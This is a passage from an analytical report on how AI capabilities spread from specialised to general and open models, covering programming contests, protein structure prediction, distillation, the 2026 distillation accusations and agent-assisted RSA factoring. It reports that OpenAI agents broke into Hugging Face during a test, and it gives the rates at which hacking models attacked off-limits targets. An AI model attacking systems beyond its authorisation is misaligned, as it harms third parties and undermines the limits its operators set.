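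### Programming

Programming contests are easier to grade than mathematics contests because the organisers can run each submitted program on hidden test cases, where it either produces the right output in time or fails. In February 2022, DeepMind announced AlphaCode, a system built for contest programming problems. It performed about as well as the median human competitor on the contest website Codeforces. Its successor, AlphaCode 2, appeared in December 2023 and reached the 85th percentile.

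According to OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), the two systems generated up to a million candidate programs per problem and then used a hand-designed procedure to choose ten to submit. General models were much worse at the time. OpenAI put GPT-4o, its main general model in 2024, at the 11th percentile.

That changed with OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model. In September 2024, OpenAI released an early version, o1-preview, which reached the 62nd percentile on Codeforces, and announced that the full model had reached the 89th. General models had therefore passed both AlphaCode and AlphaCode 2 at once. In January 2025, DeepSeek published the weights of its own reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, and reported that it reached about the 96th percentile. The developers used different sets of contests, so the percentiles are only roughly comparable.

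OpenAI then tested how much specialisation could add. It made a version of o1 called o1-ioi for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the programming counterpart of the mathematics olympiad. It gave o1 more reinforcement learning on difficult programming problems, and its engineers then designed a strategy for choosing what to submit.

The strategy took advantage of the contest's scoring. Each IOI problem has several subtasks, which earn points separately, and contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem. OpenAI generated 10,000 programs for each subtask. The model also wrote code to produce random test inputs and check that they obeyed the problem's rules. The system ran the candidate programs on 256 of these inputs and clustered programs with identical outputs, on the assumption that they probably used equivalent methods. It ranked the clusters using a learned quality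 score and the programs' test results. It then submitted the best candidates in turn, starting with the hardest subtasks.

OpenAI compared this system with early versions of o3, its next general reasoning model, which it had trained with much more reinforcement learning but given no such strategy. For each IOI problem, OpenAI used o3 to generate about 1,000 programs and submitted the 50 that the model had spent the most computation on.

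| System | Codeforces rating | Codeforces percentile | IOI 2024 points (gold: about 360) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11th | – |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd | – |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th | – |
| o1-ioi, without the strategy | 1807 | 93rd | 156, with 50 random submissions per problem |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96th | – |
| o1-ioi, with the full strategy | 2214 | 98th | 213, with 50 submissions per problem |
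| o1-ioi, with the submission limit relaxed | – | – | 362.14, with 10,000 submissions per problem |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8th | 395.64, with 50 submissions per problem |

Specialisation raised o1's Codeforces rating by 541 points, mostly through the selection strategy. o3 then scored another 510 points higher without any of that engineering. At the IOI, o1-ioi had solutions worth a gold medal among its thousands of programs but could not pick them out within 50 submissions, whereas o3 could.

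OpenAI found that o3 had learned part of the strategy on its own. On problems where answers were hard to check, o3 often wrote a second, simpler but slower program and compared the two programs' outputs on small cases. This looks a lot like Sutton's "bitter lesson".

The comparison is imperfect because o1-ioi competed live, while OpenAI tested o3 on the same problems afterwards, using a version with more recent training data. OpenAI checked that the contest came after o3's training cutoff and that the problems were not in its training set. More importantly, o3 differed from o1-ioi in its training as well as in lacking a strategy, so nobody can say how o3 would have done with the strategy added. The result supports the narrower claim that a specialised version of one model can lose to the next general model a few months later.

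In September 2025, general models also won at the finals of the ICPC, the leading programming contest for universities. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11.

The hand-designed strategy that OpenAI had dropped was soon useful again. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek et al., 2025) used a very similar one with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The method was to generate many programs, cluster them by behaviour, rank the clusters and submit from each in turn. In October 2025, it achieved the first gold-level IOI score with an open-weight model, on that year's problems. The weights had been public since August, so anyone who thought of the method could have done the same two months earlier.

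By December 2025, an open-weight model no longer needed special training to do well in programming contests. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored 492 of 600 on the 2025 IOI problems, which would have placed it tenth, and solved 10 of the 12 ICPC problems. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, DeepSeek had not trained it specifically for either contest. Its Codeforces rating was almost the same as that of Google's closed model Gemini 3.0 Pro (2701 against 2708), but it produced about 77,000 tokens, or pieces of text, per problem, compared with 22,000 for Gemini.

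### Protein structure

AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit with each other and with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published a paper about it in *Nature* in May 2024 but did not release the code or weights. Other scientists had to use a website, which limited how many predictions they could make each day and did not allow commercial work. Many researchers objected, partly because they could not check the results. Google DeepMind released the code that November but gave the weights only to academics who applied.

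By then other groups had trained their own versions. In September 2024, the US start-up Chai Discovery published the weights of Chai-1. The company reported a success rate of 77% on PoseBusters, a standard test of how well a model places small molecules on a protein, compared with 76% for AlphaFold 3. In November, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1 and reported accuracy similar to AlphaFold 3's. They published both the weights and the training code under a licence that allows commercial use. Outsiders therefore had a comparable model four months after AlphaFold 3 was published, and two months later they had one that drug companies could freely use and retrain.

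The restrictions on AlphaFold 3 covered the model but not the knowledge of how to build it. The *Nature* paper described the design in detail, and most of the training data came from a public archive of protein structures. The case fits the exception that Pilz and colleagues made for cheap biological models. The wait was about as long as the seven months for AlphaFold 2.

To support its claim to have matched AlphaFold 3, Chai Discovery had to compare its results with the figures in Google DeepMind's paper, because the AlphaFold 3 website did not let outsiders run the model on whatever molecules they chose. A similar average on one test is also weak evidence that a model matches AlphaFold 3 on unusual proteins, for which there is less data to learn from.

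Structure prediction spread directly from a closed specialised system to open specialised ones, with no general-purpose model involved. A language model can run Boltz-1 for a user, but the ability to predict the structure remains in Boltz-1's weights.

### Comparing the lags

The dates below refer to the announcement, the contest or, for most open-weight models, the release of the weights. The last column measures time from the first general-purpose model, except for proteins, where it measures from the first closed model of any kind.

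| Skill and level | First specialised system | First general-purpose model | First open-weight model | Specialised to general | Closed to open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics olympiad, silver or better | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, July 2024 | Google DeepMind and OpenAI models, July 2025 | DeepSeekMath-V2, November 2025 | 12 months | 4 months |
| Codeforces, about average | AlphaCode, February 2022 | o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 or earlier, January 2025 | 31 months | 4 months at most |
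| Codeforces, 85th percentile | AlphaCode 2, December 2023 | o1, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 9 months | 4 months |
| Informatics olympiad, gold | o1-ioi, September 2024 (only with extra submissions) | o3, February 2025 | gpt-oss-120b with a harness, October 2025 | 5 months | 8 months |
| ICPC finals, gold | – | OpenAI's system, September 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, December 2025 | – | 3 months |
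| Structures of protein complexes | AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | – | Chai-1, September 2024 | – | 4 months |

The lag between specialised systems and general models ranges from five to 31 months. The two Codeforces rows suggest that it depends on when someone finds a new method. AlphaCode 2 was far better than AlphaCode, yet general models matched both in the same month, when OpenAI found a way to make them reason at length. Before that, general models were not gaining on AlphaCode steadily enough for anyone to predict when they would match it.

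The lag from closed to open models is shorter and more regular, at three to eight months. By that stage, other developers know that the skill is possible and roughly what kind of training produces it. Contests with fixed dates make these figures less precise. For example, a general model that reached silver-medal level in March 2025 would have had no olympiad to confirm it until July.

The table includes only skills that have spread. A skill that has not yet spread has no lag to measure, so any average of the completed cases will be too short. Go is one example of a skill the table leaves out. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and volunteers later trained open-weight programs that were even stronger. But eight years after that match, no general-purpose language model could play Go at close to a professional level. Adding Go would barely change the last column,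 but it would make the column before it look like a much less reliable guide to the future.

Contest skills may also spread unusually fast because developers compete publicly for medals and can easily generate practice problems and score the answers. Hacking is probably closer to these cases than laboratory biology is, since a program can check whether an exploit works, while a single laboratory test can take weeks.

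The lags also depend on what counts as a match. With Huang and Yang's harness, commercially available models could reach gold in mathematics in July 2025, but without it they were well below silver. For the informatics olympiad, the open-weight lag is eight months if measured to the published result and six if measured to the release of the weights. Requiring a perfect ICPC score instead of a gold-medal one would remove DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale from the table. For a dangerous skill, the useful threshold is the level at which somebody could do real damage, which rarely coincides with a medal.

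### From a general model to a specialised one

Developers now routinely make specialised models out of general ones. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, on 3 September 2026, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It was the first model OpenAI rated Critical for hacking, the top level on its scale. OpenAI's *Safety overview* says Astra received this rating because, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop new ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

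Two months later, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained further for security research. It was the company's fourth hacking model of the year. OpenAI describes the model in *GPT‑6 Cyber* as a major advance in finding and fixing flaws. In an early project on Mozilla's Firefox browser, it found 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla rated as high severity.

Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Cyber stronger than Astra on most hacking tasks. Irregular, a security company that also tested the models, found the two broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long tasks with many steps. OpenAI rated both models Critical, and neither could break into the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own challenges. Irregular's comparison deserves more weight because OpenAI has a product to sell.

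The extra training was also meant to make GPT-6 Cyber attack only targets that a researcher has authorised, because OpenAI agents working on a test had broken into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, in July 2026. OpenAI tested this by surrounding a difficult target with easy ones that were off limits. Without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber attacked something off limits in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI saw no violations by GPT-6 Cyber when it was given safety instructions. But the predecessor came from an older general model, so some of the improvement may be due to Astra and not to the specialised training.

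At launch, OpenAI let only a small group of approved customers use GPT-6 Cyber, its specialised model, and by default API requests had to come from approved networks. OpenAI released Astra to paying ChatGPT customers but reserved its strongest hacking abilities for trusted testers. If Riley's account of Irregular's tests is right, Astra has most of GPT-6 Cyber's skill, and OpenAI depends on Astra's safeguards to keep ordinary customers from using that skill.

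## Training one model on another's outputs

GLM-5.3 caught up with closed models sooner than expected given its developer's budget. One likely reason is distillation, the training of one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Distillation can transfer skills from a specialised model to a general one, from a large model to a smaller one in the same family, or from a competitor's closed model to an open one. Leading developers routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. In 2026 it also became a subject of dispute between governments, after American companies and officials accused Chinese developers of secretly distilling American models.

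### How the student learns

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before each one, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and, to keep the arithmetic short, only three words can follow.

| Next word | Teacher's probability | Student's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Sydney | 0.08 | 0.40 |
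| Melbourne | 0.02 | 0.10 |

In the simplest kind of distillation, the developer fine-tunes the student to predict the teacher's finished answers token by token. This training adjusts the student to reduce the loss, −log q(y), where q(y) is the probability the student gives to the token y that the teacher wrote. If the teacher writes "Canberra" and the student gives it a probability of 0.5, the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69 in natural logarithms. If the student's probability rises to 0.9, the same as the teacher's, the loss falls to 0.11.

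A developer who can see the teacher's probabilities can use all of them at once. The loss is then the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's distribution q is from the teacher's distribution p:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. In the example it is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.08 × log(0.08/0.4) + 0.02 × log(0.02/0.1), which comes to 0.53 − 0.13 − 0.03 = 0.37. It would be zero if the two columns matched. The student learns from this one comparison that Canberra is right and that Sydney is a more likely mistake than Melbourne. It would need many sampled answers to learn this from text alone. Researchers originally used "distillation" only for this version, and Epoch AI notes that applying the word to copied text is strictly a misuse.

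In both versions the student practises on text that the teacher wrote. In use, it has to continue its own text. If it slips early in a long calculation, in a way the teacher never would, nothing in its training has shown it how to recover. On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write the attempt and the teacher score every token of it. ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for how a model chooses what to do next.) The usual loss swaps the two distributions:

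D(q‖p) = Σ q(y) log [q(y) / p(y)]

In the example this gives −0.29 + 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.51. The largest term comes from Sydney, to which the student assigns 40% and the teacher 8%. The swapped version penalises the student mainly for producing outputs that are unlikely under the teacher, and fairly lightly for omitting ones the teacher might have produced. That suits a small student, because if the teacher can solve a problem in two good ways, the student only needs to learn one.

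On-policy distillation resembles reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own attempts. But reinforcement learning often gives a single reward for a whole attempt, while in distillation a teacher model scores every token, so even a failed attempt is informative. The method requires a good teacher model that already exists.

Outsiders generally cannot do this with a closed model, because the developer's interface doesn't return the model's probabilities for text that another model wrote. They can still train the student on the closed model's finished answers, or ask the closed model to grade the student's attempts in writing and use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning.

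### From specialists to one general model

DeepSeek regularly uses distillation to build its general models. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained V3 partly on the outputs of a reasoning model from its R1 series. Like that model, V3 then began checking and reconsidering its work, and its reasoning improved noticeably. DeepSeek still kept control of the style and length of V3's answers.

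A year later the company did this with a set of specialists. For *DeepSeek-V3.2*, it used large-scale reinforcement learning to train a separate copy of one pretrained base model for each of six domains: mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general agent tasks, agentic coding and agentic search. The specialists then generated training examples for their domains, and DeepSeek trained a single model on all of them.

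DeepSeek reports that this model performed only marginally below the specialists and that a further round of reinforcement learning across all the domains closed the gap, but it does not give the figures. Training separate copies has the practical advantage that each domain can have the settings it needs. For example, DeepSeek found that a penalty to keep the model close to its starting point helps in some domains, but that mathematics can do better with a weak penalty or none.

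In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), on-policy distillation entirely replaced the final round of mixed reinforcement learning. More than ten specialists act as teachers for one student, and the loss adds up the student's distance from each of them:

L = w₁D(q‖p₁) + w₂D(q‖p₂) + … + w_N D(q‖p_N)

Here pᵢ is the distribution of teacher i and wᵢ is a weight reflecting that teacher's importance. The student is meant to follow the mathematics teacher on mathematics problems and the coding teacher on programming problems.

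Estimating each distance from only the token the student wrote takes little computation. In the Australian example, the estimate would be log(0.5/0.9) = −0.59 half the time, when the student writes Canberra, and log 5 = 1.61 the other half. The average is the correct 0.51, but neither estimate is close to it. DeepSeek writes that this noise often makes training unstable, so it compares the full distributions instead. With a vocabulary of over 100,000 tokens and teachers that can each have trillions of weights, the stored probabilities would not fit in memory, so DeepSeek saves only the last internal state of each teacher and recomputes the probabilities when it needs them.

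Moonshot AI seems to have settled on much the same method. *Kimi K3*, a set of research notes published on Hugging Face, describes how Moonshot used on-policy distillation to merge nine specialist models, divided by domain and by how long the model reasons, into its K3 model.

It is hard to tell from these releases how much the merging method itself contributes, because the developers changed so much else. Before any post-training, the smaller V4 model's base version beat V3.2's on most tests with fewer than half the weights. DeepSeek also changed how it rewards answers that a program cannot check.

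Still, these recipes make the move from specialised to general models harder for outsiders to see. AlphaProof and o1-ioi were public systems, and months passed before a general model matched them. DeepSeek keeps its specialist models internal, so outsiders see only the general model trained on their outputs. The method only works when the teacher and student produce the same kind of output. AlphaFold outputs the positions of atoms, so it has no next-token probabilities for a language model to match.

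### From large models to small ones

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 along with several much smaller models distilled from it. DeepSeek made the smaller models by fine-tuning other companies' open-weight models on about 800,000 examples, which Epoch AI estimates at around four billion tokens. It did not apply reinforcement learning to them.

DeepSeek also tried the alternative of training a base model directly with reinforcement learning, using one with 32 billion weights from Alibaba's Qwen family (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The table gives scores on AIME (an American mathematics contest), MATH (a large set of contest problems) and GPQA Diamond (hard multiple-choice science questions).

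| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled from R1 | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled from R1 | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled from R1 | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled from R1 | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| Direct reinforcement learning | 32 billion | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |

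At 32 billion weights, copying R1's worked solutions beat trial and error by a wide margin on AIME and a small one on MATH. Even the distilled model with 7 billion weights did better on AIME than the larger one trained by reinforcement learning. (R1 uses 37 billion weights for each token but has 671 billion in all, so the students save far more memory than the second column suggests.)

Scores also fall much faster on some benchmarks than on others as the student model gets smaller. The smallest model keeps most of R1's score on MATH, but on GPQA it scores not far above the 25% expected from guessing. A small model can apparently learn how to work through school-level mathematics more easily than it can store a lot of scientific knowledge.

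On-policy distillation has since done better. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Alibaba's Qwen team, 2025) describes a model with 8 billion weights that had already learned from a larger model's text and scored 55.0% on AIME. Further reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 chip-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. This is the cleanest comparison of the two methods because both runs began with the same model, but the chip-hours leave out the time spent training the teacher.

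Epoch AI used results like these to estimate how much compute distillation saves. R1's students matched the GPQA scores of ordinary models trained with several times more pretraining compute, and the MATH scores of models trained with at least hundreds of times more. Epoch AI was suspicious of so large a difference, so it looked at broader sets of tests and found two rough indications. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but its developers also used methods other than distillation, so this is an upper limit on what distillation contributed. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although OpenAI's mini models do worse on questions that need a lot of factual recall. Overall, Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, and it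 would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept all of them.

### The accusations of 2026

Suspicions that Chinese developers were distilling American models predate the public evidence. According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers noticed in 2024 that people allegedly connected with DeepSeek were extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's interface. When DeepSeek released R1, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled OpenAI's models.

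Much more detail appeared in February 2026. Google reported an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare, and OpenAI said it had also been a target. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave the fullest account, accusing three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

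| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What the requests were after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, marking answers against a rubric, inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning and tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. It says the developers went through resellers that spread requests over large networks of accounts and replaced each account as soon as Anthropic banned it. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of ordinary customers.

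The requests fit the methods available to an outsider. DeepSeek's accounts gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have led there, which produces worked solutions for a student model to copy. They also had Claude grade answers, so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. A single request of this kind looks harmless, but Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns because near-identical prompts arrived tens of thousands of times from accounts that shared timing and payment methods.

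Anthropic observed the accounts and their requests directly, but it inferred which companies were behind them. The inference appears strong. Anthropic says request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and led to specific researchers at DeepSeek, and that industry partners had seen some of the same actors on their own services. Nobody outside Anthropic can check the logs. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

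That the companies then trained on what they collected is a further inference. The evidence is strongest for MiniMax, because Anthropic caught that campaign while it was still running and could compare it with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. An ordinary customer might also switch that quickly, but it is hard to think of a reason other than training for so many repetitive requests aimed at so few skills.

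Anthropic's least well supported claim is its broadest, that these developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Showing this would require training a model with and without the Claude data, which only the accused companies could do. Anthropic competes with those companies, and it used the claim to defend export controls on chips, which it already supported.

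More accusations followed, some with less public evidence. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that in late June Anthropic accused Alibaba of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted up to August. By then, according to WDEZ, Anthropic had accused seven Chinese developers, including Xiaomi.

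### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and claimed that it was competitive with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (Gordon, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*). Six days later Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, wrote on X, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable". He also alleged that Moonshot had acquired advanced Nvidia chips. The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was considering sanctions and adding the company to a trade blacklist.

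Kratsios did not say what the information was. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that researchers quickly objected to the lack of evidence, and that some pointed to technical innovations in K3 itself.

China's Ministry of Commerce also replied, saying that the accusations lacked evidence and any legal basis, in a statement that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The ministry argued that Chinese models appear too soon after American ones to have been copied from them, and that American companies also distil Chinese models.

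The ministry's argument from timing does not rule out that Moonshot used Fable 5 to train K3. Fable 5 was available by June at the latest, when Anthropic suspended access to it. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, so Moonshot had probably begun pretraining it before anyone outside Anthropic could use Fable. But Moonshot could still have fine-tuned K3 on a few billion tokens of Fable's output in the weeks before release. If Moonshot did use Fable, it most likely used it to improve a model that was already strong.

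The ministry's complaint about double standards has some basis. Gordon notes that Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5 to generate training data. But K2.5 has open weights, so nobody needs a false identity to learn from it. In *The Distillation Panic* (2026), Lambert argues that the phrase "distillation attacks" blurs this distinction. Every developer distils, Lambert says, and the alarm should be about jailbreaking, faked identities and broken terms of service. The Trump administration has made a similar distinction. In Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), Kratsios calls "legitimate AI distillation" vital to open innovation.

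K3's weakness at hacking may be a clue that it was trained on Claude's answers. It scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, while the leading American models averaged 76.2% with their safeguards switched off. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that a model distilled from Claude would have this weakness. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a dataset of Claude's answers would contain a lot of ordinary programming and hardly any exploits.

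That is possible, but Moonshot may simply not have trained K3 much on hacking. Z.ai faced the same filters, and US agencies have accused it of distillation too, yet its GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on the same test a month later through further post-training. A low hacking score is therefore poor evidence of distillation, and a higher one would not have ruled it out.

In September the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies also called distillation the "critical core"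 of the companies' model development. A count of extracted tokens cannot establish that distillation mattered more than everything else the developers did, though intelligence agencies may know things about the companies' plans that outsiders don't.

### How much distillation explains

The amount of data roughly limits what each developer could have gained. If an exchange averages 10,000 tokens, a figure Epoch AI takes from Lambert, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges come to about 130 billion tokens, Moonshot's 3.4 million to 34 billion and DeepSeek's 150,000 to 1.5 billion. Lambert thinks as much data as MiniMax's would be enough to improve a model's post-training meaningfully. DeepSeek's total is less than half of the roughly four billion tokens it used to train its own small models on R1's outputs.

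These estimates could be far off. The agencies' figure of "billions of tokens" for six companies sounds like less than the 166 billion estimated here for three, though the phrase is vague enough to include both amounts. DeepSeek may have had accounts that Anthropic never found. It also used some of its requests to have Claude grade answers, and a grade a few words long can influence training on a much longer answer that DeepSeek's own model wrote. But the differences between the three companies are so large that "Chinese developers distil Claude" cannot mean the same thing for all of them.

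The lag gives another way to judge the effect. GLM-5.3 caught up in four to seven months, depending on the test, where Epoch AI's best-guess rate of progress implies about ten for a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget. To catch up in six and a half months, a developer would have to get about 2.3 times as much out of its compute as the theory assumes. For four months the figure is about four times. (Z.ai's real handicap was probably bigger than tenfold, so these figures are on the low side.)

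A several-fold saving from distillation would be enough to cover this. Epoch AI considers distillation the most convincing of the explanations it examined for how developers with little compute keep up. However, several other possible advantages would fit the lag equally well if they were as large.

Followers also catch up by working out how the leaders' methods work. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which a leading developer jumps ahead with a new kind of model and the others identify the advance, reverse-engineer it and close the gap, partly with the help of distillation. In its data, the time open models take to catch up has halved with each new generation. Reasoning models spread quickly after o1, for example, even though OpenAI did not show users o1's full reasoning and competitors could not simply copy it. Epoch AI has heard that Anthropic had its own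 version working in about two weeks, though Anthropic was not short of compute. Leaders can also learn from followers. DeepSeek published GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each answer against the model's other answers to the same question, and anyone can use it.

Talent is a weaker explanation for followers catching up early, because their researchers would have to be consistently better than the leaders'. Chinese developers have many excellent researchers, and a shortage of chips may push them towards efficient designs. But Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

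The developers' own reinforcement learning probably matters a lot. DeepSeek spent more than 10% as much on V3.2's post-training as on its pretraining, and performance kept improving as it spent more. It assembled about 85,000 tasks for its agents, including about 50,000 for web search and 25,000 for repairing software. For a smaller set of general tasks, such as planning a trip within a complicated budget, an AI agent invented each problem and wrote a program to check the answer. DeepSeek kept only the tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 tries. On a sample of 50, its earlier model V3.2-Exp succeeded 12% of the time, and the best closed model tested succeeded 62% of the time. A model can learn a lot from tasks like these without a teacher model, because the checking program supplies the reward. Epoch AI, again following Lambert, thinks distillation alone is unlikely to produce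 a model that reasons well across many settings, so followers have to do this work anyway.

In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls K3 "somewhat distilled" and suspects that its benchmark scores overstate its abilities. But he attributes many of its gains to its size, as it was the largest open model up to then.

Attempts to detect distillation by examining finished models have been inconclusive. Some researchers identify words and phrases that each model uses unusually often, then group models with similar phrasing into a family tree. This evidence suggests that DeepSeek moved from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google's. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give it, and mentions similar suggestions that Anthropic's models learned from DeepSeek's. A model can also pick up another's phrasing by accident. DeepSeek says it trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books,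 with no synthetic data, but the web contains a growing amount of model-written text. For V4, DeepSeek filtered out mass-produced machine-generated text.

None of this evidence suggests that open models would fall far behind without closed ones to copy. If distillation triples what a follower gets from its compute, which is within Epoch AI's several-fold range, a developer that lost this advantage would need about five more months to reach a given level of capability, assuming the rate of progress stayed the same. Losing a fivefold advantage would add about seven months.

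The MATH scores of models distilled from R1 suggest that the saving could be much larger for one narrow skill. Someone who wanted only a hacking model would not need to copy Claude's knowledge of history or its prose style. But closed developers filter answers about hacking more heavily than most other answers, so that person would have to get past the filters or build the skill through trial and error.

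## General models that operate specialised tools

A language model cannot learn AlphaFold's skill by distillation, but it can run AlphaFold. With a harness that executes programs, a general-purpose model can look for a suitable tool, prepare the input, run the program, fix any errors and explain the result. The user no longer needs to know how to operate the tool. This matters because many scientific tools are just folders of code with no menus and sparse instructions.

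A specialised skill can spread through tool use without anyone training a new model. A model that gets better at programming also gets better at operating many tools, including those not designed for language models.

### The factoring records of September 2026

The clearest example so far comes from code-breaking. RSA, a widely used encryption system, is secure only while nobody can work out which two prime numbers were multiplied to make a given large number. In 1991 the company RSA Security published a list of such numbers as a challenge, according to Scientific American.

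The number field sieve, the best method known for ordinary computers, looks for two squares that leave the same remainder when divided by the target. If the target is 91, 10² = 100 and 3² = 9 both leave a remainder of 9, so 91 divides their difference, 10² − 3² = (10 − 3) × (10 + 3) = 7 × 13. For a number with hundreds of digits, a computer first collects billions of partial matches (the sieving), then solves an enormous system of equations to find a combination that produces two squares.

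A free program called CADO-NFS does all this. In 2020 researchers used it to factor RSA-250, an 829-bit number. According to *RSA-250 Factored* (2020), the job took a few months on tens of thousands of machines, equivalent to one processor core working for about 2,700 years.

That record lasted until 3 September 2026, when Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored the 862-bit RSA-260. Cognition's Devin coding agents helped Lu move the most computationally demanding parts of CADO-NFS onto graphics processors (GPUs), tune the settings and organise the run. The computation took roughly two weeks and about 4,900 GPU-days, which Lu valued at $414,000, according to kjfriedo in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*.

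Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor an 896-bit number, as he announced in *RSA-896* (2026). According to *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話* (technews, 2026), Claude adapted the same program to GPUs and scheduled the work on up to 2,048 of them whenever Anthropic's regular jobs left them idle. The run took ten days.

Neither Lu nor Weis used a new algorithm. Lu estimates that the sieving cost about a tenth of what it would have with the best earlier public methods. It is hard to say how much of that saving came from the agents, because moving the program to GPUs would have helped whoever wrote the code. Both men worked at AI companies and had data-centre hardware. The records are therefore evidence that agents can save experts a lot of skilled programming, but weaker evidence about what a beginner could do.

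Many organisations with large numbers of GPUs could factor 1024-bit RSA keys, which some old equipment still uses. Ivezic (2026) explains in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that they could not factor today's standard 2048-bit keys. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* estimates that factoring a 2048-bit key would be about 35 billion times harder than factoring RSA-896.

By November, agents were doing more than adapting the software. Google DeepMind's agents worked with cryptographers and found two ways to make attacks on 1024-bit RSA keys cheaper, one for forging signatures and one for factoring the keys (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*).

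Factoring suits agents unusually well because the software already existed and anyone can check the answer with one multiplication. By contrast, a biological tool outputs a prediction, which may be wrong even if the agent runs the tool perfectly.

### Choosing a biological tool

In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a study for the US research organisation RAND, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested agents on biological tools. They had in mind a user with a background in the life sciences but no experience with specialised design software. They cite an index of more than 1,100 AI-enabled biological tools released since 2019, so even finding the right one takes some knowledge.

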